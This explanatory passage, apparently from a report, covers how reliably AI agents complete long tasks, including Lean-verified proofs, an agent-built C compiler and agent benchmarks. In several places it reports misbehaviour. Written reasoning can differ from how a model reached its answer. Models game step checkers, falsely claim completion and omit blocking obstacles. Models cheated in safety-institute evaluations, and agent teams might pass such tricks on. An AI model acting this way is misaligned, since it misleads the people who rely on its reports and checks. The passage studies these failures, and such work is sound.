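A checker can judge only the steps that a model writes down. The model may do part of the work silently, as GPT-6 Astra did when it followed chains of up to ten lookups without writing anything. It may also write steps that have no effect on its answer.

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) tested this indirectly, with arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps. It compared the written steps with the correct values for ten models that usually showed their work. For seven of them, 12% to 20% of the examples had a correct final answer despite a wrong step. Some of these errors were small approximations that may not have affected the result. In other cases, the model may have used the correct value in its calculation after writing the wrong one, which would mean the written steps were not the calculation that produced the answer. The test cannot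 detect cases where every written step is correct but the model reached its answer another way.

Step rewards could make this worse, because they reward how the text looks. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, training a model against a step checker raised its score, but 43% of the gain disappeared when the researchers rephrased the model's answers.

This is less of a problem when the written work is the product. The checker in DeepSeekMath-V2 grades the finished proof, which is valid or invalid however the model found it. A chemist following a recipe needs the right quantities and temperatures, whatever reasoning led to them. The model's real reasons matter more when people have little other evidence, for example when it recommends one route to a drug over another and nobody has tried either.

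## Machine-checked proofs as the strongest case of long reasoning

The checkers in the previous section were models, and most of them missed some errors. Mathematicians can use a much stricter checker called a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every inference follows the rules of logic. In 2026, AI agents working with proof assistants completed proofs that contain tens of thousands of theorems. These proofs are the best evidence so far that AI systems can finish very long reasoning without an error.

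### What a proof assistant checks

The most widely used proof assistant in this work is Lean. Here is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof in the last line:

```
theorem alice (Approved HasPass MayEnter : Prop)
    (rule1 : Approved → HasPass)
    (rule2 : HasPass → MayEnter)
    (fact : Approved) : MayEnter :=
  rule2 (rule1 fact)
```

This is a simpler version of the earlier example about Alice and the laboratory. The first line introduces three statements: she has approval, she has a pass, and she may enter. The next lines assume two rules and the fact that she has approval. The claim to prove is that she may enter. The proof uses the first rule to show that her approval gives her a pass, then the second to show that the pass lets her enter.

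If a model skips a step and writes `rule2 fact`, Lean reports an error because the second rule needs a pass and the fact only supplies approval. Lean will report the same error each time the model submits that step.

People and models write long proofs using short commands, such as one that simplifies an equation, and other programs expand these commands into single inferences. Bugs in those programs are tolerable because a much smaller program, called the kernel, checks everything they produce. A user can also export a proof and check it independently (de Moura, 2026, *The State of Lean*), so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it.

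Lean almost never accepts a wrong proof, so by the formula for checking with retries, the model's accuracy hardly affects whether the result is right. Suppose 99% of a model's attempted proofs are wrong and the checker misses one wrong proof in a billion. The model needs about 100 attempts per theorem, but the chance that a project with 30,000 theorems contains an error is only 0.3%. If each accepted proof instead had a 0.01% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in the project would be 95%.

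The kernel has had bugs, though. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of numbers. It was invalid, but Lean accepted it. According to Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers pushed a fix one hour after receiving the bug report.

A bug like this is worse than a random miss, because anyone who finds it can use it to "prove" anything. Checking proofs with a second kernel written by other programmers offers some protection. One such kernel, nanoda, did not have this bug, but Lean (2026) notes that Kumar had also shown how a single proof could exploit separate bugs in both kernels.

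### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which took Wiles about a year to repair, partly with Richard Taylor's help. The corrected proof runs to 129 pages and relies on a great deal of earlier mathematics. Formalizing it requires writing out every inference in Lean, including the ones a human reader would fill in.

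Anthropic's agents did this in 11 days in August 2026. Anthropic reports that their first attempts failed because they lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after the team moved to Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, describes the platform as a single tree of statements linked by Lean proofs.

An agent trying to prove statement A can show that A follows from B and C. Lean checks that inference at once, before anyone has proved B or C, and other agents can then work on B and C in parallel. So Lean checks how a problem is split as well as the parts. In the earlier example of counting people at three meetings, every count could be right and the total still wrong. In Lean, the agents would get stuck, because nobody can prove that the three counts add up to the number of different people.

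The agents could still waste time trying to prove a B that was false, so other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a false lemma (a minor theorem used to prove others) that passed one of these reviews on the last day. Another agent then found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first reviewer had only reasoned about. About an hour and a half before the proof was complete, an agent realized that it had approved a different false lemma because it had cancelled a term on the wrong side. Neither mistake could have made the final theorem wrong, because Lean would not have accepted a proof of a false lemma.

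The finished proof has 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 smaller lemmas and 13 million lines of code. It took about six billion output tokens, or roughly 200,000 per theorem. People wrote the one-line statement of the final theorem but no other mathematics. Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, sometimes told the agents what to work on first.

The platform's "proved" mark meant only that each statement followed from the ones directly below it. If the proof of A used B and the proof of B used A, both could pass that check without either being proved. The team therefore recompiled everything and built it as a single project, because the build would fail if any of the proofs were circular. Both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted the result.

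Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports a second run, in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours. They had neither Prove2Me nor a researcher to direct them. One agent led the other 999, and they shared notes and tasks through a database. However, they started with a list of 59 intermediate milestones, the definitions used in them, and 47 proved lemmas from the first run. Much of the planning was therefore done before they began.

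### The classification of finite simple groups

A group describes symmetry. For example, a cube has 24 rotations that leave it looking the same, and these form a group. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the classification theorem lists every finite simple group. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

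The startup Axiom Math formalized it in 24 days. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. The agents began with a blueprint of 108 milestones, and Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that the work was split into about 380 smaller tasks. People played a larger part than in the Fermat project. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors, some for mathematics and some for engineering.

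| Project | Agents | Time | Lines of Lean | Guidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fermat, first run | Dozens | 11 days | 13 million | Final statement, published proofs, occasional priorities |
| Fermat, second run | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | About 1.9 million | 60 statements, definitions, 47 proved lemmas |
| Finite simple groups | Dozens | 24 days | 43.1 million | Blueprint, published proofs, direction by staff |

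The agents found many errors in the published arguments. Most were small, such as misprints or a missing condition, but 34 were more significant. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the key steps. Huxiu reports that John Walter's 1986 proof relied on a claim that is false for the group PSL₂(49). Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its proof was wrong. Axiom's team worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to find another route, which required proving a new theorem.

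So the human proof contained a wrong step for 40 years, but its conclusion was still true.

### How long these chains are

Many of the Fermat proof's 29,511 theorems do not depend on one another, so the proof is not a chain of 29,511 steps. FormaTheoria, a Chinese project that formalized part of the classification, gives a better idea of how long the chain might be. Han (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that one of the project's proofs has 30,298 statements, about as many as the Fermat proof has theorems, and that its longest chain of dependencies has 458 levels.

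The longest chain therefore has a few hundred steps if each step is a whole statement, and almost certainly more than a thousand if each step is a single inference, since an average of three dependent inferences per statement would already give 1,374. Statements outside the longest chain also have to be right if the final theorem needs them. So AI systems have already completed far more than a thousand steps correctly, when each step is an inference and an almost perfect checker tests it.

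### Following a known route and finding a new one

These theorems were already known to be true, and the agents that formalized them had published proofs to follow. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human effort to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem at Imperial College London, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from Claude's proof but a lot about what formalization can do, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The agents still had to fill in a huge number of details and sometimes found shorter routes, but there was rarely any doubt that the whole approach could work.

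In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Mathematicians had long wondered whether a smooth flow could develop infinite speeds. The proof shows that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reports in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. If they all worked the whole time, that is about a century of work for a single agent.

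A computer checked this proof too, but a proof checker gives little guidance on which approach to try. When it rejects an attempt to prove a lemma, the lemma may be false, or the agent may have made a mistake. In the Fermat project, the agents could often settle such doubts by checking the published mathematics. With an open problem, they may have to try many constructions that lead nowhere. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute affects how much of the approach the agents found by themselves, but not whether the proof is correct.

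The reliability of accepted proofs also doesn't show how often an attempt produces one. Axiom reports that its system AxiomProver attempted the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition in Lean, solving eight by the end of the competition and the other four over the following days. Lean had checked every finished proof, but a third of the problems were still unsolved at the deadline. Companies also tend to announce successes rather than failures, so the published projects don't show how many large attempts fail.

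A time horizon measures the success of attempts, whereas Lean makes the accepted results reliable. A model that fails 99 times out of 100 would be nearly useless without a checker, but it can be useful with Lean, because Lean identifies the attempt that succeeded.

### Why mathematics suits long chains

Checking a proof takes much less work than finding it. The complete Fermat proof compiles in just under six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores. That is at most about 70 seconds of one core's time per theorem, while writing each one took 200,000 tokens. The agents can therefore check every theorem as they go.

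A failed attempt also does no damage, because an agent can delete a bad proof and start again from the same position as often as its budget allows.

Finally, other agents can reuse a theorem without reading its proof, because later steps depend only on its statement. This keeps the context short and lets it leave out earlier failed attempts, which avoids many of the problems with clutter and self-conditioning found in the controlled experiments.

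The agents reused less than they could have. About two in five theorem statements in the Fermat proof files repeat one from another file word for word, and more than 300 files contain their own copy of the same basic lemma. A shared library can reduce this duplication. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a library of about 16 million lines that people and agents can import into new proofs. The library is based on a 7,500-page reference work on geometry.

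### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

Lean checks that a proof establishes its formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement means what its author intended. The Lean manual says that the check is meaningful only if one believes the statement has that meaning.

Buzzard gives an example of a formal statement that looks right but is false in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. Someone might state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then a^n + b^n is not equal to c^n". But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and the two sides are equal when a, b and c are all zero.

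Someone would eventually notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the author adds conditions to exclude zero but types "c is less than a" instead of "c is greater than 0". Then c^n is always smaller than a^n, so it can't equal a^n + b^n, and the proof takes a few lines. Lean would accept the proof, although the statement has almost nothing to do with Fermat's theorem.

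The risk depends more on how many definitions a statement uses than on how long its proof is. Fermat's theorem can be stated in one line using only whole numbers and powers, so a mathematician who knows Lean can check the statement in a minute. The statement of the classification relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of rare groups that Lean's standard library mostly lacks. Those definitions make up only about one line in 7,700 of the project, but Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the ones for the rare groups.

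Buzzard considers Axiom's proof by far the best evidence that the definitions are right. If a wrong definition had left a real simple group off the list, the theorem would be false and the agents could not have proved it. The proof is weaker evidence that no definition is too loose. Letting in groups that don't belong would make the theorem easier to prove, so somebody still has to read the definitions.

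Sometimes the formal statement is correct but covers less than the paper it comes with. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. For around 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture that has been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result, but a reader who sees only that a paper comes with Lean code could easily assume that it does. Informal proofs are even less safe, and three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

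A tool called the comparator guards against some of these problems. A person first writes the intended statement in a short reference file. According to Ecosyste.ms, the tool then checks that the submitted proof uses the same statement and definitions, that it relies only on permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. The axiom check also catches "sorry", a placeholder that lets Lean users leave part of a proof unfinished. Testa (2026) warns in *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project 2* that one undetected placeholder could make a proof of several million lines worthless, and that AI agents do not always act in good faith.

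Anthropic ran the comparator on the Fermat proof with a reference file that used only Lean's standard library. Anthropic also derived the library's version of the theorem from the agents' version. Many of the proof's intermediate definitions are unusually narrow, but that can't weaken the result because the final statement doesn't use them.

The comparator still can't check whether the reference file states the intended theorem. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers translated into Lean by AI, states that people need to verify that the formal statements are faithful to the originals. In the FormaTheoria project, the system stopped at doubtful cases and passed them to people.

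A proof about software has a similar limit. A blogger at kirancodes.me had Claude look for bugs in a file-compression program verified in Lean. In more than 105 million test runs, Claude found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in the software that runs Lean programs. It also found a way to crash or stall the compression program through a part that nobody had verified.

For a drug recipe, Lean could check that the quantities add up or that a calculation follows from a chemical model, but not whether the model describes the real molecule. The proof would have to assume that it does, just as the first example assumed Alice's approval, and Lean does not test assumptions.

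## Reports from software, office and laboratory work

Lean checks each inference quickly and almost never makes a mistake, but most work has no checker that good. Programmers can run thousands of tests in minutes, though tests miss some bugs. In an office, someone may need an hour to check a spreadsheet, and a chemist may wait days to learn whether a reaction worked. The evidence that AI agents can do long jobs is also weaker for office work than for software, and weakest for laboratory work.

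### A compiler from 2,000 sessions

A C compiler translates programs written in the language C into instructions that a processor can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one from scratch in two weeks, without internet access. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and 140 million output tokens, and cost just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can build a working version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three kinds of processor. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

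Each agent ran in a loop. It chose a task, reserved it by writing a small text file, wrote and tested some code, merged the code with the others' work and ended its session. A new session then started with no memory of the last one. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, let the agents choose their tasks and spent most of the effort on the tests and their feedback. Carlini writes that the tests had to be nearly perfect because otherwise Claude would solve the wrong problem.

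As long as hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. The Linux kernel was harder because it is effectively one huge test, so all the agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

Carlini solved this with GCC, a long-established compiler. A program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug was not in the files compiled with the agents' compiler. If it failed, the program switched some of those files to GCC and tried again. When one file out of 4,096 causes the failure, halving the candidates each time finds it in 12 builds. Different agents could then fix bugs in different files. Finding pairs of files that worked separately but failed together took a further search.

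Using GCC therefore turned a single final test into thousands of smaller ones. A recipe for a new drug can't be tested this way, because nobody has a version of step 400 that is known to be right and could be swapped in.

The project stalled when new features and fixes kept breaking parts that already worked. Carlini tried hard to remove several remaining limitations but did not fully succeed. Even with every optimization on, the code the compiler produces runs more slowly than GCC's with all of them off. One small part of Linux for ordinary PCs has to fit into 32 kilobytes, and the agents' version took up more than 60, so the compiler calls GCC for that part. A test that only checked whether Linux starts would not reveal this.

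If a step is one session, the project took about 2,000 steps, averaging 70,000 tokens of output each. Many of these steps did not depend on one another, and later sessions repaired earlier mistakes, so they were not a chain of 2,000 correct steps. But the project fits the joint reading of Schmidt's forecast, in which models, tools and people complete the work together.

It was also an unusually favourable case, because C has a detailed specification, large test suites and a reference compiler. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) summarizes a review by Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools. Lattner was generally impressed, and argued that design and stewardship matter more when AI automates implementation.

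### Benchmarks with hundreds of turns

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, July 2026) contains 46 tasks, such as repairing a broken program for analysing climate data. Agents type commands into a terminal, and each turn is one step. Hidden tests give partial credit, and a task counts as solved if the agent earns at least 95% of the available credit.

The average run took 239 turns and 89 minutes, just under the 90-minute limit. The best of 17 models, Grok 4.5, solved 13 of the 46 tasks (28%), and the average model solved 6%. Runs that earned between 75% and 95% of the credit were almost twice as common as runs that passed.

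The October version has 77 tasks and a three-hour limit. In Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, GPT-6 Astra leads with 37 tasks solved, or 48%. Most of the apparent progress comes from the new tasks. Astra solved 24 of the 30 "reconstruction" tasks, in which an agent sees examples of what a scientific or engineering program does and has to write one that behaves the same way. On the other 47, nearly all of them from the July version, it solved 13, as many as Grok 4.5 had solved in July with half the time. (The comparison is rough, because the researchers had repaired some faulty tasks in between.)

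GPT-6 Astra made an average of 214 model calls per task, but much of that average comes from failed runs that continued until time ran out. It solved 22 tasks within 50 steps. An average of hundreds of turns therefore does not show that agents succeed at tasks that need that many. The number of steps depends on the model as well as the task. MiniMax M3 needed a median of 218 steps for the tasks it solved, compared with 68 for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two did not solve the same set.

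Agents often claimed to have finished when they had not. GPT-6 Astra typically made its first claim of completion after seven minutes, and in runs it never solved, it made 24 claims on average. Across all models, 92% of the claims came from runs that never passed. Here, hidden tests rejected each false claim and the agent had to continue, but a user without such tests has to decide whether to believe the first claim.

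### How a long run keeps going

Two weeks of work does not fit into a context window, so agents have to keep information outside it. Carlini told the agents to maintain progress files, and an agent stuck on a bug would often keep a list of the approaches that had failed. The test programs printed only a few lines and saved the details in log files, which the agents could search. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) list "context compaction", which replaces older parts of the context with something shorter, as a standard component of agent software.

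A summary can leave out something that later matters, and a wrong note affects every session that reads it. The same problem appeared on a small scale in Serval's counting experiment, where a model continued from a wrong count and never corrected it.

A fresh start removes failed attempts from the context. It can also save a lot of money, because the software normally resends the whole history to the model on every turn. In the October benchmark, the third hour accounted for 51% of the estimated spending but only 21% of the solutions. A solution found in the third hour cost about $700, compared with $90 in the first. The estimates ignore discounts for repeated text, so the real gap is probably smaller. But the new session has to work out where the project stands, which took Carlini's agents significant time.

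Checkpoints protect the work itself. Version-control software such as Git stores every version that a programmer commits. If the latest change breaks something, the agent can return to a version that passed the tests, which is called a rollback. Carlini added automatic tests and stricter rules when the agents began to break old features, to keep such changes out of the shared code. In the October benchmark, 65 runs ended with a clearly lower score than they had reached after 30 or 60 minutes. Most of these runs were on games or puzzles, where a later move can ruin a good position.

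Rollback works best when the tests detect a mistake soon after it happens. If an error from session 200 is found in session 1,500, rolling back would discard 1,300 sessions of other work. Writing a fix usually makes more sense, but the fix may break something else.

People often do the final check on AI's work. At Google, AI generates 75% of new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*.

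Boonstra (2026), an engineer at Google, writes that the bottleneck in the team's work moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. If a person spends only five minutes reviewing each of 1,000 steps, the review takes 83 hours, or about two working weeks. Reviewing every tenth step would take about a working day, but an error could then affect up to nine more steps before anyone checked.

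### Office work

Sun and colleagues released *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of professional work done on a computer, in June 2026. More than 250 experts helped build it, many by submitting projects that had taken them days or weeks. One task is to calculate legal fees from a billing register, and another is to lay out a circuit board. Programs compare the agent's files with reference files that the agent can't see. At release, the best agent, which used GPT-5.5, solved less than half of the tasks in the easiest group and less than 10% of those in the hardest.

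Scores have risen since then, though the current version uses a different selection of 122 tasks. The first two columns below come from a late-November copy of the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. The last column is calculated from them, assuming a fully solved task earns full credit.

| Model | Tasks fully solved | Average score with partial credit | Average score on unsolved tasks |
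| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 77.4% | 58% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 74.4% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 71.6% | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 73.1% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | 48.4% | 26% |

Only four tasks separate Gemini 4 Carbon from GPT-6 Astra, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This copy of the leaderboard does not include GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI says the model beats GPT-6 Astra's score by 5.2 points and costs less than a third as much. If the score is the share of tasks fully solved, and OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra matches the leaderboard's, GPT-6.2 Astra would fully solve about 48% of tasks.

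The last column suggests that errors become harder to catch as models improve, because their failed work contains more that is correct. A reader can dismiss a nonsensical spreadsheet within a minute, but may send a client a mostly correct one without noticing that a total is wrong.

These scores also apply only to work that a program can grade. Sun and colleagues rejected proposals such as "design an RPG game with monsters", because no reference file could show whether the result was good. In their version, the agent has to reproduce an existing game, so that a program can compare the maps and characters. Much office work is more like the rejected proposal.

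Results on other office benchmarks vary too widely for a single number to describe how reliable agents are at office work. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* gives a top score of 75.5% for tasks in banking, law and consulting that take a professional several hours. Snorkel AI lists a best result of 15.8% on MBABench 2.0, in which agents build financial models in spreadsheets.

The longest chain of office work in the terminal benchmark has 70 stages. In it, the agent acts as a company's outside lawyer in four legal matters, with about 600 documents. On average, the models earned at least half of the credit, which is respectable for a benchmark but would be very poor for a law firm.

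How a benchmark grades answers also affects what a pass means. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, notes that automatic rules establish only the requirements their tests cover. Many benchmarks use a language model to judge reports and presentations, and one uses a jury of three. Models on a jury may share blind spots, as the nine-model panel described earlier did. Another benchmark, MCP-Atlas, passes an answer that contains 75% of the required facts. If a second agent then relies on one of the missing facts, its work may be wrong even though both tasks passed.

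### Failures that pass a weak check

Some mistakes are hard to find because the agent's own report leaves them out. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two of the company's tests, the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Suppose an agent has to add up a company's sales in 12 countries but can't find the file for Portugal. If it adds up the other 11 and doesn't mention the missing file, a reader who only checks the arithmetic will find nothing wrong.

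OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. A simple program that compares the list of countries with the list of files would also help, but somebody has to think of that check in advance. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers also complained about unproductive loops and tasks that ended too early. OpenAI believes some of these testers had missed last-minute improvements to the models.

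An agent can also cheat, which means getting a task accepted in a way that its instructions rule out or that its user clearly did not want. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes tests in which an agent has to find a hidden string of text by breaking into a simulated computer system. Checking only the string doesn't show whether the agent solved the problem or used a prohibited shortcut. All five models tried to cheat, and GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1%. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all its evaluations of what models can do.

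Even a much lower rate would matter in a long project. If a model had an independent 0.5% chance of cheating on each of 100 subtasks, it would have a 61% chance of completing them all without cheating. At 5% per subtask, that chance would be 0.6%. The rates in ordinary work may be higher or lower than in these tests, depending on how much opportunity to cheat the work offers.

Agents in a team may not cheat independently of one another. Shared notes and a shared code base let a team work for weeks, but every new session might also learn from them how an earlier one cheated on the tests. If the agents then used the same trick, a vote among them would not expose it.

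### Laboratory work

Schmidt's recipes were for problems in medicine, materials and climate, where many steps are physical. Some research in these fields is done on a computer, and agents are fairly good at that part. GPT-6 Astra has the top score, 68.1%, in Snorkel AI's listing of Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of computer tasks from researchers' own work. But in the October terminal benchmark, the scientific computing and simulation category had the lowest average score.

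Physical steps take time because cells have to grow and crystals have to form before anyone can examine them. If each of 1,000 dependent steps takes a day to check, the chain takes 2.7 years even if nothing goes wrong. If each takes a week, it takes 19 years. Running many experiments side by side doesn't speed up a chain in which each step depends on the result of the one before.

Slow tests are also a reason to test less often. Suppose a step goes wrong 1% of the time and a test takes as much work as 25 steps. By the same arithmetic as for checkpoints in a calculation, it is best to test about every 39 steps. Roughly one stretch in three then fails and has to be repeated, and the thousand-step chain takes as much work as about 2,430 steps.

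That plan works only if the laboratory can go back to the last good checkpoint, which is much harder with physical material than with a computer file. To make a checkpoint, a chemist has to set aside some of the material, which then can't be used in the next step. Storing half of what remains at each of five checkpoints leaves one thirty-second of the material for the first attempt. Some steps, such as giving a drug to a patient, can't be undone.

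Chemists also lose material when every step works. The yield of a reaction is the amount of product as a share of the most that the starting material could give. At a good yield of 90% per step, 30 steps in a row leave 0.9^30, or 4%, so a chemist has to start with enough material for 24 times the amount of product needed. Leaving even 4% after 1,000 steps in a row would take an average yield of 99.7% per step.

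Yields compound by the same formula as errors, but a 90% yield means that the step works and 10% of the material is lost or turns into something else, not that the step fails one time in ten. Checking or retrying the step cannot recover that material.

Chemists reduce the loss by making parts of a molecule separately and joining them late. Suppose a molecule takes 30 steps: 14 to make one half, 14 to make the other, and two to join them and finish the product. No part of the molecule then goes through more than 16 steps, so a yield of 90% per step gives 19% overall, compared with 4% if all 30 steps were done in sequence. A plausible thousand-step recipe in chemistry would need many short branches like these rather than one long line.

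Breadth also helps when a laboratory can test many candidates at once. Suppose a model designs new proteins to bind to a particular target in the body, and each design has an independent 10% chance of binding. Testing 22 designs gives a 90% chance that at least one binds, so a success rate that is far too low for each step of a chain can be good enough for a single round of design. As with Lean, the test identifies which attempts succeeded.

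However, each round takes laboratory time, and binding is only an early requirement for a drug. A protein that binds may still be unstable, toxic or ineffective against the disease.

Faster design could therefore leave a laboratory with more to test than it can handle, much as faster coding left Boonstra's team with more to review. A software team can automate many of its tests, but a laboratory still has to wait for cells to grow, however fast the models are.

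### What company reports can show

Many of these results come from companies that sell the models. A report of a success can show that a system has done something at least once, with the help the report describes, but it rarely shows how often the system would succeed. A company that tries 20 projects, each with a 10% chance of working, has an 88% chance of having at least one success to report.

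The same selection can affect public data. Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes that OpenAI had accepted into the public code of Codex between April 2025 and June 2026. In a small but growing share of cases, one contributor's work from a single day would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. This is good evidence of faster output, although the times are estimates by three AI models. But the data include only accepted changes, so they don't show how many attempts people threw away.

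Reports are more informative when they include failures. Li and colleagues, several of whom work at Tencent, list 24 of the 77 tasks in the October benchmark as unsolved by any model, including Tencent's own. Carlini lists what the compiler can't do. He had also tried the same project with earlier models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. Still, Carlini describes only one full run with Opus 4.6, which isn't enough to show how often repeated runs would succeed.

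Independent benchmarks fix their list of tasks in advance, so they count every failure, but their runs usually end within a few hours. On *Agents' Last Exam*, Gemini 4 Carbon averaged 77 minutes per task, while the compiler took two weeks. The evidence on the longest runs is mostly single successes, and the failure rates come from much shorter work.
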